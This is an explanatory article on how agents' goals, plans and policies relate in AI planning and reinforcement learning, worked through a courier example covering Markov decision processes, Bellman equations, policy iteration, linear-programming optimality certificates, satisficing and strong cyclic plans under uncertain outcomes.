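# How an agent's goals and its plans constrain and justify each other

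## What are goals, plans and policies?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about. A person, an animal, a delivery robot and a chess program can all count as agents. An agent's goal is what it is trying to bring about, and a plan is a course of action for achieving it. The goal and the agent's knowledge of the world together determine which plans are worth following. The agent's actions, in turn, limit the goals that an observer can sensibly ascribe to it, and its abilities affect which goals it should hold.

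Several fields have formally modelled parts of this relation. Classical planning looks for sequences of actions that lead from a known starting point to a goal. Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn how to act from numerical rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Philosophers of action ask whether adopting a plan gives an agent any reason to keep the goal behind it. These fields share most of their concepts but differ in some of their notation.

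### A courier with two routes

A courier has to get from a depot to a clinic. The bridge route takes 2 moves and the road takes 4. The courier earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the clinic and nothing for anything else. To begin with, each move has exactly the result the courier expects, and the courier always knows where it is.

A formal model starts with the state, s, which describes the situation at one moment. The courier example has six states: the depot, the bridge, three stops along the road, and the clinic. An action, a, is a choice open to the agent in a state. At the depot, the courier can "take the bridge" or "take the road"; at each stop on the way, the courier can "go on" to the next state. The agent takes one action per time step.

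The transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For any one state and action they add up to 1. In the courier's world as it stands, each of them is either 0 or 1, so that P(bridge | depot, take the bridge) = 1. (Texts on planning often write γ(s,a) for the state that follows an action. This invites confusion, because in reinforcement learning γ is the discount factor, which comes up shortly.)

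Everything outside the agent is its environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) draw the boundary closer to the agent than most people would. They count whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, and the calculation of the reward. The courier may know exactly how its reward is calculated, but it cannot decide that sitting in the depot counts as a delivery.

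States must have the Markov property, which means that, given the present state and action, earlier events make no difference to what happens next. Sutton and Barto treat this primarily as a requirement on how the state is described, and secondarily as a claim about the world. For example, if a courier slows down after making three deliveries, "at the depot" isn't a sufficient description, and the state must also record the deliveries.

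### Plans and policies

A history, hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ), is the record of states and actions up to time t. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance, ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. In classical planning, a problem consists of a model of the environment, an initial state and a set of goal states, and any plan that ends in one of the goal states is a solution. The courier's problem has at least two:

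- ⟨take the bridge, go on⟩
- ⟨take the road, go on, go on, go on⟩

In the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, Nau (2025) calls a solution minimal if no part of it is itself a solution, shortest if no other solution has fewer actions, and optimal if no other solution costs less. Both of the courier's plans are minimal, and the bridge plan is shorter. If the bridge had a high enough toll, the road plan would cost less.

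A policy, π(a|s), is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent may meet. Some policies, written π(a|h), use the whole history instead. The difference between a policy and a plan matters when the agent is off the expected route. If someone sets the courier down at the second stop along the road, the bridge plan is useless because its first action is not available there, but a policy still tells the courier to go on. As long as every move has its expected result, a plan and a policy can produce exactly the same behaviour, which is why classical planning can use plans alone.

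### Rewards and decision processes

A reward, R(s,a,s′), is a number attached to a step. For the courier it is 1 on the move that enters the clinic and 0 on all other moves. The agent's task is to make the accumulated total as large as possible, and most models shrink later rewards before adding them up. The discount factor, γ, is the number below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With r₁ for the reward of the first move, r₂ for the second and so on, the total is

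G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The courier's γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 on the second move and 0.9³ = 0.729 on the fourth.

This is Sutton and Barto's convention, in which a reward on the next move counts in full. Others start discounting one step earlier. For example, in Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. Under Sutton and Barto's convention, the exponent would be 14. The choice of convention multiplies the value of every arrival by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two arrivals is worth more.

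Without discounting, an agent that runs forever could accumulate an infinite total reward, and infinite totals are hard to compare. Discounting also favours getting things done sooner. Murphy offers another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the task ends at the next step. The courier's job would then have a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step, and the courier should expect it to last about ten steps. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward.

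Together, these pieces make a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, P, R, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Every policy in an MDP has a value function, V(s), which gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows that policy. The Bellman equation links the values of neighbouring states. An optimal policy, π*, is one that no other policy beats on the measure set by the goal, which in an MDP is expected discounted reward.

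In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives observations, o, that may not reveal the state. The model therefore also includes P(o|s), the probability of observing o in state s. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so when it sees a door, it could be in many different places. Such an agent has to rely on its belief state, b(s) = P(s|h), the probability it assigns to each state given h, which now records both observations and actions. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which each observation reveals the state.

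### Four ways to write a goal

In an MDP, the states, actions and transition probabilities describe the world, while the reward R and discount factor γ describe what the agent is after. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates the environment from the "objective specification", which is anything that ranks all the policies available in that environment. The paper compares 17 formalisms for specifying objectives, one of which is a reward with a discount factor. Four basic forms of goal are enough to start with.

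| Form | Notation | A version for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Set of states to reach | a set S_g of goal states | S_g = {clinic} |
| Temporal-logic condition | a formula φ, true or false of each history | ◇[clinic]: "eventually at the clinic" |
| Reward function | R(s,a,s′), with γ | 1 on arrival, otherwise 0; γ = 0.9 |
| Preference ordering | h ⪰ h′: "h is at least as good as h′" | any arrival over none, and earlier over later |

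The rows describe slightly different goals. In the first two, the bridge and the road are equally good because both end at the clinic, while in the last two it is better to arrive early.

**A set of goal states** sorts plans only into those that succeed and those that fail, which is often enough. But it does not distinguish between failures, and an agent can miss its goal in many ways, some much worse than others, as Poole and Mackworth point out in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*.

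**A temporal-logic condition** applies to the course of a history as well as its end. Such conditions are usually written in linear temporal logic, which has four main operators: ○ ("next") refers to the next state, ◇ ("eventually") to at least one state from now on, □ ("always") to every state from now on, and U ("until") to a condition that must hold until another becomes true. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) pair a set of goal states with "now", "next" or "eventually", and combine these goals into sequences. "First the bridge, then the clinic" becomes ⟨◇[bridge], ◇[clinic]⟩, a sequence of depth 2. The courier's bridge plan satisfies it and the road plan does not, although both end in the same place. Goals can also be joined by "or", as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

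Small differences in a formula can change which behaviour satisfies it. Suppose we write the instruction to reach the kitchen eventually and turn on the dishwasher in the very next step as ◇(kitchen and ○ dishwasher). A robot can walk in and out of the kitchen ten times and still satisfy this formula, as long as it turns on the dishwasher at the end of one visit. Richens and colleagues define their sequences so that only the first visit counts, and a robot that doesn't turn on the dishwasher then has failed the whole goal. Under either definition, the formula gives each history a 1 or a 0, so it ranks policies by their probability of success, and two histories that both satisfy it are equally good.

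**A reward function** ranks policies by expected discounted total reward, so it can express degrees, such as a little better, much worse, or good but late. Changing the numbers can change the goal. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step before it escapes, which gives it a reason to hurry. If it instead received +1 for escaping, with no discounting, a slow escape would yield the same total as a quick one. Rewards can also imitate the simpler forms to some extent. Murphy describes a goal-conditioned MDP, in which the reward is 1 when the agent is in the requested goal state and 0 otherwise. But Subramani and colleagues show that a temporal-logic formula can express some rankings of policies that no ordinary reward function can, and vice versa.

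**A preference ordering** compares outcomes two at a time, without attaching numbers to them. In its simplest form it ranks single states or histories, which is not always enough to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. *Values*, a page on a wiki about the theory of agents, gives an example in which going left leaves things as they are, while going right leads to something good or something bad. Knowing that good beats neutral and neutral beats bad does not settle which way to go. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) solves this by using an ordering over probability distributions of histories. Such an ordering ranks gambles directly. It also ranks policies, because a policy in a given environment produces a distribution of histories.

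Preferences over distributions are the most detailed of the four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, in effect regard other ways of stating a goal as incomplete specifications of preferences, which can usually be completed in more than one way. For example, the courier's S_g = {clinic} is compatible both with an ordering that favours early arrival and with one that does not depend on arrival time.

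### Terminal and instrumental goals

A terminal goal is one that an agent holds for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one that an agent holds because reaching it helps the agent reach another goal. Being at the clinic is the courier's terminal goal, and being on the bridge is at most an instrumental one.

People use the verb "want" both for goals and for the actions that serve them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the example of someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. He supposes that the sister will live with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. If her life has value 1 and her death value 0, giving the drug has an expected value of 0.9, and not giving it has an expected value of 0.3. These expected values of actions depend on the values of the outcomes and on a belief about what penicillin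 does. If the person believed instead that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would still want their sister to live, but they would want to keep the drug away from her.

An agent can value something for its own sake and still give it up for something it values more. Yudkowsky imagines that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. A person who then chose not to save her would still value her life terminally, but would value other things more.

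The same distinction matters when writing a reward function. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. A programmer who also rewards it for capturing pieces turns a useful means into an end, and the program may learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game.

### Goal, policy and world model

All four ways of writing a goal can leave out how the world works. Bowling and colleagues emphasize that a goal defines which histories are desirable, while the environment limits which ones can happen. The transition probabilities are separate from the goal, and the agent rarely knows them exactly. A world model is an approximation of these probabilities that could be used to predict the results of actions. Richens and colleagues write it as P̂(s′|s,a) and require it to be within some error ε of the true P(s′|s,a).

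Richens and colleagues draw the goal, the policy and the world model as a triangle in which any two lead to the third.

1. **A goal and a world model yield a policy.** This is planning. Given the map and the instruction to reach the clinic, the courier can work out a route.
2. **A policy and a world model yield a goal.** This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, given a model of the environment. An observer who has the map and sees the courier cross the bridge and stop at the clinic can try to work out what it was after.
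3. **A policy and its goals yield a world model.** An observer without a map, who knows where the courier wants to go and sees which way it turns, learns something about the routes.

The third inference requires an agent that can be given different goals. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|h,g), takes the requested goal g as an input and acts accordingly, so an observer can request one goal after another and compare the responses. Richens and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the responses of a competent agent of this kind contain an approximate world model.

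Knowing two of the three (goal, map and policy) may not be enough to determine the third. A goal and a map can leave several policies tied for best. Behaviour on a single map usually fits many goals. A courier who crosses the bridge and stops at the clinic may have wanted to reach the clinic, or only to cross the bridge. Richens and colleagues note that an observer needs to know the optimal behaviour in several environments to fully determine a reward function, and the policy for several goals to recover the whole world model. If the courier is only ever sent to the clinic and always chooses the quickest way, its turn onto the bridge shows that the bridge is no slower than the road, but not how long either takes.

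## When does a goal justify a plan?

When every action has one known result and the goal is a set of states, the goal justifies any plan that leads from the start state to a state in that set.

The function f(s,a) gives the state that follows action a in state s. Checking the bridge plan takes two lookups on the map: f(depot, take the bridge) = bridge, and f(bridge, go on) = clinic. The clinic is in the goal set, so the plan is valid. The road plan needs four lookups and is also valid. A plan fails if it ends outside the goal set, or if it includes an action that isn't available at that point, as ⟨take the bridge, take the road⟩ does.

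### Checking a plan backwards

The check can also run backward, starting with the states from which the plan's last action leads into the goal set. The bridge plan ends with "go on", which leads to the clinic from two states, the bridge and the third road stop. The action before that, "take the bridge", leads to either of those states only from the depot. The courier starts at the depot, so the plan works.

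This backward step is called regression. In the *Regression Planning* section of *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth use it to find plans as well as to check them. Their search moves between subgoals, each of which specifies only some features of the situation. They note that this is often more efficient than searching through complete states.

The forward check follows a single path, while the backward check also gives, for each point in the plan, all the states from which the remaining actions would succeed. The rule "At the bridge or the third stop, go on" therefore works however the courier got there. The planning method in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* collects such rules. It computes optimal plans for a set of training problems, regresses the goals through those plans, and then replaces specific objects with variables. The resulting rules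 can solve other problems of the same family directly or narrow the search for a solution.

### Why the justification depends on a model

Both checks rely on f, which the courier gets from its map. If the bridge closed last week and the map is older than that, the courier is still justified in choosing the bridge plan, given what it knows, but the plan will not get it to the clinic. "Valid" and "optimal" therefore have to mean valid and optimal in a given model, and whether that model fits the world is a separate question.

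Leike (2016) distinguishes planning from reinforcement learning in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. In a planning problem, the agent knows the true environment and the only difficulty is computation, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent has to learn what the environment is like.

A goal doesn't rule out any policy unless the agent treats some environments as likelier than others. A policy is Pareto optimal over a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. Suppose a courier's goal is to reach a clinic, but it only drives in circles around the depot. In some computable environment, circling the depot opens the only gate to the clinic and a courier that drives straight off never arrives, so driving in circles is sometimes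 the better policy.

An agent can assign each environment a prior probability and maximise its expected reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent, does this for all computable environments, and Leike proves that an unlucky choice of prior makes it misbehave drastically. An agent using Thompson sampling instead draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike shows that this agent's value converges to that of the optimal policy in the long run. So experience can correct a bad model, but what the agent is justified in doing at any given time still depends on the model it has then.

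### The Bellman optimality equation

The discussion below assumes that the map is correct. The validity check accepts both of the courier's plans, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. A reward function can rank the plans by the values it assigns to states.

Let r(s,a) be the expected reward of taking action a in state s. If Gₜ is the discounted total reward from time t onwards, it splits into the next reward and everything after it:

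Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Taking expectations under a policy π that picks one action π(s) in each state gives the Bellman equation for that policy:

V_π(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) V_π(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the courier's world there is only one, so the sum equals that state's value.

Now let V*(s) be the most that any policy can earn from s. Choosing a policy from s means choosing a first action and a way to continue from each state it may lead to. By the Markov property, what the agent can earn from s′ does not depend on how it got there. The best continuation from s′ is therefore worth V*(s′), whatever the first action was, and only that action is left to choose:

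V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The expression in brackets is the action value, Q(s,a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q(s,a).

With a finite number of states and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution. Suppose two functions satisfy it, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. The right-hand side averages the values and multiplies them by γ before taking the maximum, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most γd. Since they equal the left-hand sides, d ≤ γd, which is only possible if d = 0.

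For the courier, the calculation runs backwards from the clinic, like the regression above but with numbers in place of sets. There is nothing left to earn at the clinic, so its value is 0. The bridge and the third road stop are each one move away and have value 1. The second stop has value 0.9 and the first 0.81. At the depot, taking the bridge is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and taking the road is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The courier should take the bridge, and V*(depot) = 0.9. (The bridge has value 1 only because of where it leads, which makes its value a measure of instrumental worth.)

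Other rewards give the values a different meaning. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, with no discounting. The optimal value of a state is then minus its distance from the goal in expected steps, so the courier's depot has a value of −2. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third place is never shorter than the best direct route. The distance between two places can differ by direction, as it can in a town with one-way streets.

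### Policy iteration

The courier's map has no loops, so one backward pass finds all the values. On most maps an agent can return to a state it has already visited, and there is no obvious place to start. Policy iteration deals with this by starting from any policy and alternating two steps:

1. **Policy evaluation** computes the value of every state under the current policy.
2. **Policy improvement** compares the actions in each state using those values, and switches to the best one.

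When the policy is fixed, the Bellman equation contains no maximum, so evaluating the policy means solving one linear equation per state. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Iteration*, writes these equations as V = r_π + γP_πV, where the vector r_π holds the expected rewards under the policy and the matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities. The solution is V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π, where I is the identity matrix.

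Suppose the courier's first policy is to take the road. Evaluation gives the depot a value of 0.729. It also gives the bridge a value of 1, even though the courier never goes there under this policy, because a policy has to specify an action for every state. At the depot, the improvement step compares 0.9 for the bridge with 0.729 for the road and switches to the bridge. A second evaluation raises the depot's value to 0.9. No further switch would be an improvement, so the process stops.

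It isn't obvious that this works in general, because the improvement step relies on the values of the old policy π, and these are out of date as soon as the agent switches to the new policy π′. Van Roy's proof goes roughly as follows. By the choice of π′, following it for one step and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. This is true from every state, including the one the agent reaches after the first step, so following π′ for two steps before returning to π is at least as good as following it for one. Repeating the argument shows that following π′ forever is at least as good as following π from every state.

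If the values don't change at all, they already satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, and the policy is optimal. Otherwise at least one value has gone up and none has gone down, so the process can never return to an earlier policy. There are finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so it must end, and it can only end at an optimum. (An implementation should keep the current action when another is merely as good. Otherwise it may switch back and forth between equally good policies forever.)

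In practice, policy iteration is often quick. Van Roy applies it to a queue of up to twenty customers, where the agent chooses between slow and fast service, and the policy converges in six rounds. But the proof only guarantees that the process ends, and with two actions in each of 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, prove that policy iteration can take exponentially long, even when every action has a certain result and no state has more than two actions. Their construction makes the algorithm step through policies in binary counting order, so each extra bit doubles the number of rounds. Earlier exponential examples needed actions with random results.

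The slow version is the standard one, which updates all states at once. Dantzig's rule instead makes only the single change of action with the largest expected gain, then evaluates again. When each action has only one possible outcome, the number of rounds it needs is at most a polynomial in the number of states and actions, whatever the discount factor. The standard version also has a polynomial bound if the discount factor is fixed. Zhong and Ye's examples rely on discount factors that get extremely close to 1 as the number of states grows, so they don't apply to a courier with γ = 0.9.

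### How values prove that a policy is optimal

Even if an optimal policy was hard to find, it may be easy to check. The reason comes from linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The programme for an MDP is

minimise Σ V(s), subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a.

Any V that meets these constraints is an upper limit on the agent's expected return. For any first action, V(s) is at least the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted V(s′) of the next state. Applying the same limit to each later action extends it to whole plans, because discounting shrinks the remaining V term towards zero. V* also meets the constraints, so it is the lowest of these upper limits, and *Linear Programming* (Van Roy, 2025) shows that it is the programme's only solution. This holds even if the states have different weights in the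 sum, as long as every weight is positive.

The slack of a constraint is the difference between its two sides, V(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′). When V = V*, the slack is V*(s) − Q(s,a), which is how much the agent loses by taking a once and behaving optimally afterwards. A constraint is tight when its slack is zero. At the courier's depot, the bridge constraint is tight and the road constraint has a slack of 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171.

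Every linear programme comes with a second one, its dual. Here the unknowns of the dual are x(s,a), the discounted number of times the agent uses action a in state s:

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), subject to x(s,a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s′, Σ x(s′,a) = w(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

In the second constraint, the sum on the left runs over the actions available in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. Since w(s′) is the number of agents that start in s′, the constraint requires the total use of s′ to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. According to the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* (2026), which follow Puterman's textbook on MDPs, every policy gives a set of x(s,a) that meets these constraints. Conversely, dividing x(s,a) by the total use of state s gives the probability of choosing a in s.

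Suppose one courier starts in each of the five states other than the clinic. The table shows the solutions to both programmes, which are the optimal values and the optimal use of each action.

| State and action | V*(s) | Q(s,a) | Slack | Use x(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, take the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Depot, take the road | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0 |
| Bridge, go on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
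| First stop, go on | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Second stop, go on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Third stop, go on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.71 |

The bridge has a use of 1.9 because one courier starts there, which counts as 1, and another arrives from the depot a move later, which counts as 0.9. Only the moves from the bridge and the third stop earn a reward, so the total is 1.9 + 2.71 = 4.61. The values of the five states also add up to 4.61.

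This is no coincidence. Multiply each of the dual's equations by V(s′), add them all up, and rearrange. For any V and x that meet their constraints, the result is

Σ w(s)V(s) − Σ x(s,a)r(s,a) = Σ x(s,a) × slack(s,a)

The left-hand side is the upper limit minus what the policy earns. The right-hand side cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every action the policy uses has a slack of zero. This condition is called complementary slackness. In the table, every row has a zero under slack or under use.

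An optimal policy therefore uses only tight actions, and V* is a certificate that it is optimal. Someone with the map, a policy and a list of values can confirm that the policy is optimal by checking that the values satisfy every constraint and that the policy's actions are tight. For the courier, this takes six short calculations. The checker doesn't need to look at any other policy or know how anyone found this one. The same formula gives the loss from a bad choice. A single courier that starts at the depot and takes the road uses an action with a slack of 0.171 once, so it earns 0.171 less than the optimum.

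The method is the same when actions have random outcomes. In a two-state example from Van Roy, the agent earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and its attempts to stay or move succeed nine times out of ten. With γ = 0.9, the values of states 1 and 2 are 9.1 and 8.1. Staying in state 1 and moving from state 2 are tight, and the other two actions each have a slack of 0.72.

The dual also makes it easy to add side conditions. Suppose the bridge has a toll of 1 and a courier starting at the depot may spend only 0.5 per trip on average. The bridge plan exceeds the budget, and the road plan earns 0.729. The best policy within the budget is to choose between them by a coin toss, which earns 0.8145. Without the budget, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

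Large problems are harder to certify, because the programme needs a constraint for every action in every state. Van Roy describes an attempt to use it for Tetris, on a board ten bricks wide and twenty high. It approximated the value function with 22 features of the wall, such as the height of each column and the number of holes, and kept only the constraints for states sampled during play. The resulting policy can play the game. But without most of the constraints, V may not be an upper limit, so it can't be used to prove anything about optimality.

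In classical planning, a valid plan sets an upper limit on the cost of reaching the goal. Proving that the plan is optimal also requires showing that no other plan costs less. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) introduces certificates for this, based on linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1. The certificates can also prove that a task has no valid plan, and a third party can check them independently. The paper shows how to make A*, a standard search algorithm, produce such proofs with modest extra work.

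### Ties

There is often more than one optimal policy, even though V* is unique. Suppose the town builds a second bridge with the same travel time as the first. The depot then has two tight actions. Taking either bridge is optimal, and so is choosing between them at random, even with different odds each day. Any policy that takes only tight actions is optimal. If ten states along the way each had two tight actions, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal policies even without randomising.

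When several plans tie as the best way to achieve a goal, the goal justifies each of them but doesn't require any particular one, so the agent has to choose on some other basis, such as habit or the order of a list.

The rule that any policy of tight actions is optimal depends on discounting. Suppose the courier can also wait at the depot. With γ = 0.9, waiting for one move is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so waiting has a slack of 0.09. Without discounting, the depot is worth 1 both before and after the wait, so waiting is tight. A courier that waits forever would use only tight actions but never deliver anything, so the certificate would also need a proof that the courier eventually arrives under the policy.

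### Near-optimal and satisficing standards

An agent often doesn't need the best plan. One way to relax the standard is to accept any policy whose value is within a tolerance ε of the optimum. With ε = 0.2, the courier may always take the road. With ε = 0.1, it may choose the road at random with a probability of up to about 58%, since each percentage point lowers the policy's value by 0.00171.

A small tolerance for each decision can allow a large loss over the whole plan. Suppose the courier accepts any action with a slack of at most 0.1. That rules out the road, which would get it to the clinic, but allows it to wait at every step forever. Each wait has a slack of 0.09, and the discounted number of waits is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the total loss is 0.9, which is everything the courier could have earned. In general, a tolerance of δ per decision can lead to a total loss of up to δ/(1 − γ).

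Near-optimal policies can also look quite different from the optimal one. In Van Roy's queue, the best policy switches to fast service when thirteen customers are waiting. A policy found by an approximate method switches at nine and does almost as well.

The other common way to relax the standard is satisficing, which goes back to Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon doubted that people facing complex choices can do the calculations that economic theory required. In his model, an agent sets an aspiration level, searches for an option that meets it, and takes the first one it finds. A house seller, for example, might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Although $25,000 is still better than $16,000, Simon points out that offers often come one at a time, so the seller may never get to choose between the two.

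Simon explains the difference in terms of linear programming, where finding the best programme is a different task from finding a feasible one, which only has to meet all the constraints. A satisficing agent treats a minimum pay-off as one more constraint and stops searching when it finds any feasible solution. For the courier, this means adding Σ x(s,a)r(s,a) ≥ k to the dual, where k is the aspiration level. Both plans meet this constraint at k = 0.7, only the bridge plan does at k = 0.8, and neither does at k = 0.95.

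A satisficing standard may permit many plans or none. If it permits several, the order of the search decides which one the agent takes. A courier with k = 0.7 that looks at the road first will take it and never work out what the bridge is worth. Simon suggests that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which tends to keep the number of satisfactory options small. The standard can also save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked only for a clearly good move, fewer than 100 variations were enough in each of the two positions he tried.

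In an appendix, Simon works out the house seller's best aspiration level, or acceptance price, for each day. It equals the price the seller can expect if the house doesn't sell that day and all later acceptance prices are optimal. This is the Bellman equation again, and the seller can solve it backwards from the last day, but only with almost complete knowledge of the odds of every future offer. A seller without this knowledge can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust.

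Whether an agent loses anything by satisficing depends on how good its model is. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research and distinguishes risk from uncertainty, terms economists commonly use for known and unknown probabilities. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, but it can be highly effective under uncertainty. A courier that settles for 0.7 gives up at most 0.2 if its map is right, but if the travel times on the map are rough guesses, the bridge's calculated advantage of 0.171 may not be real.

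## What changes when actions have uncertain results?

Until now, every move has had the result the courier expected. Now suppose that when the courier is on the bridge, "go on" fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise leads to the clinic. The example has two versions, which differ in what happens after a failure. In the lost-parcel version, the parcel falls into the river and no later action can recover it. In the retry version, the courier is still on the bridge and can try again. The road is as reliable as before, and the courier still sees the result of each move.

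In the retry version, a fixed sequence of actions can no longer guarantee delivery. The plan ⟨take the bridge, go on⟩ delivers the parcel with probability 0.7. A second "go on" would cover one failure, but that action isn't available if the courier is already at the clinic. Even if the courier could skip surplus actions, a plan with n attempts would still fail with probability 0.3ⁿ. The policy "on the bridge, go on" avoids both problems because it applies for as long as the courier is on the bridge.

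Helmert and Nebel's lecture slides *AI Planning* give two examples: hitting a coconut may have no effect, and building a house of cards may go wrong and leave the builder further from the goal. In both cases the agent may have to return to the same state several times, and there is no upper limit on the number of steps.

Policies take more work than plans because they have to cover many more situations. In *On the Problem of Comparing Two Models for Rational Decision Making*, Parsons and Simari (2003) count the states of a simple grid world in which an agent scores by moving to holes that appear and disappear at random. A state consists of the agent's position and the current pattern of holes, so a 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states and a 5 × 5 grid has more than 838 million. An agent that knows where it starts can leave out the states its policy never reaches.

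### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Non-deterministic planning handles uncertain results without probabilities. Its model gives only F(s,a), the set of states that may follow action a in state s. For the courier, F(bridge, go on) is {clinic, parcel lost} in one version and {clinic, bridge} in the other. In *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003) distinguish three kinds of solution, which they call plans, although each is a policy in the sense used here.

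- A **weak plan** has some chance of reaching the goal. At least one possible course of events under the plan ends there.
- A **strong plan** is guaranteed to reach the goal. Every possible course of events ends there, and none of them loops.
- A **strong cyclic plan** reaches the goal by trial and error. It may loop, but from every state it can lead to, some course of events under the plan still ends in the goal, and the plan never ends anywhere else.

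Taking the road is a strong plan in both versions. Taking the bridge is only a weak plan if a failure loses the parcel, but it is a strong cyclic plan if the courier can try again.

Baral, Eiter and Zhao show in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning* that an agent can find strong cyclic plans in time polynomial in the size of the state space. In effect, their algorithm crosses out every state that has no path to the goal, then every action that may lead to a crossed-out state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the lost-parcel version, it first crosses out "parcel lost", then "go on" at the bridge. The bridge now has no actions left, so the algorithm crosses out the bridge and then "take the bridge", leaving only the road.

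A strong cyclic plan doesn't rule out an endless run of failures. Whether the courier should worry about this depends on why crossings fail. In *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) call an action fair if each of its possible results keeps occurring as long as the agent keeps repeating the action in the same state. They prove that strong cyclic plans are exactly the policies that always reach the goal when every action is fair. Strong plans reach it even when the results are adversarial. It is reasonable to assume fairness if gusts of wind stop the courier, but not if a guard on the bridge can turn the courier back every time. In that case, the courier needs to take the road.

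A model can also mix the two assumptions, or make fairness conditional. For example, an agent that keeps taking blocks off a pile will eventually clear it, provided it puts blocks back only finitely often.

Probabilities can justify the fairness assumption. Helmert and Nebel note that if every possible result has a probability above zero, a strong cyclic plan reaches the goal with probability 1. The courier's chance of still being on the bridge after five attempts is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

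Even so, these three categories are coarse. A weak plan may succeed 999 times in 1,000 or once in 1,000, and a strong cyclic plan may need two attempts on average or two million. The agent needs the probabilities to choose between plans of the same kind.

### Three aims that come apart

When every move had a certain result, the bridge was the best route to the clinic by any measure that favours speed. When results are uncertain, the goal "reach the clinic" can mean at least three things: maximise the probability of arriving, minimise the expected number of moves, or maximise the expected discounted reward.

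In the lost-parcel version, a crossing earns 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The bridge state is therefore worth 0.7, and taking the bridge from the depot is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The road is still worth 0.729, so the courier should now take the road.

In the retry version, a failed crossing costs one move and leaves the courier where it was. If v is the value of being on the bridge, then

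v = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × v

which gives v = 0.7/0.73, or about 0.959. Taking the bridge from the depot is worth 0.9 times that, or about 0.863, so the bridge wins again.

| Route | Chance of delivery | Expected moves | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, parcel lost on failure | 0.7 | 2 per trip, or infinite if only delivery ends the count | 0.63 |
| Bridge, retry on failure | 1 | 2.43 | 0.863 |
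| Road, in either version | 1 | 4 | 0.729 |

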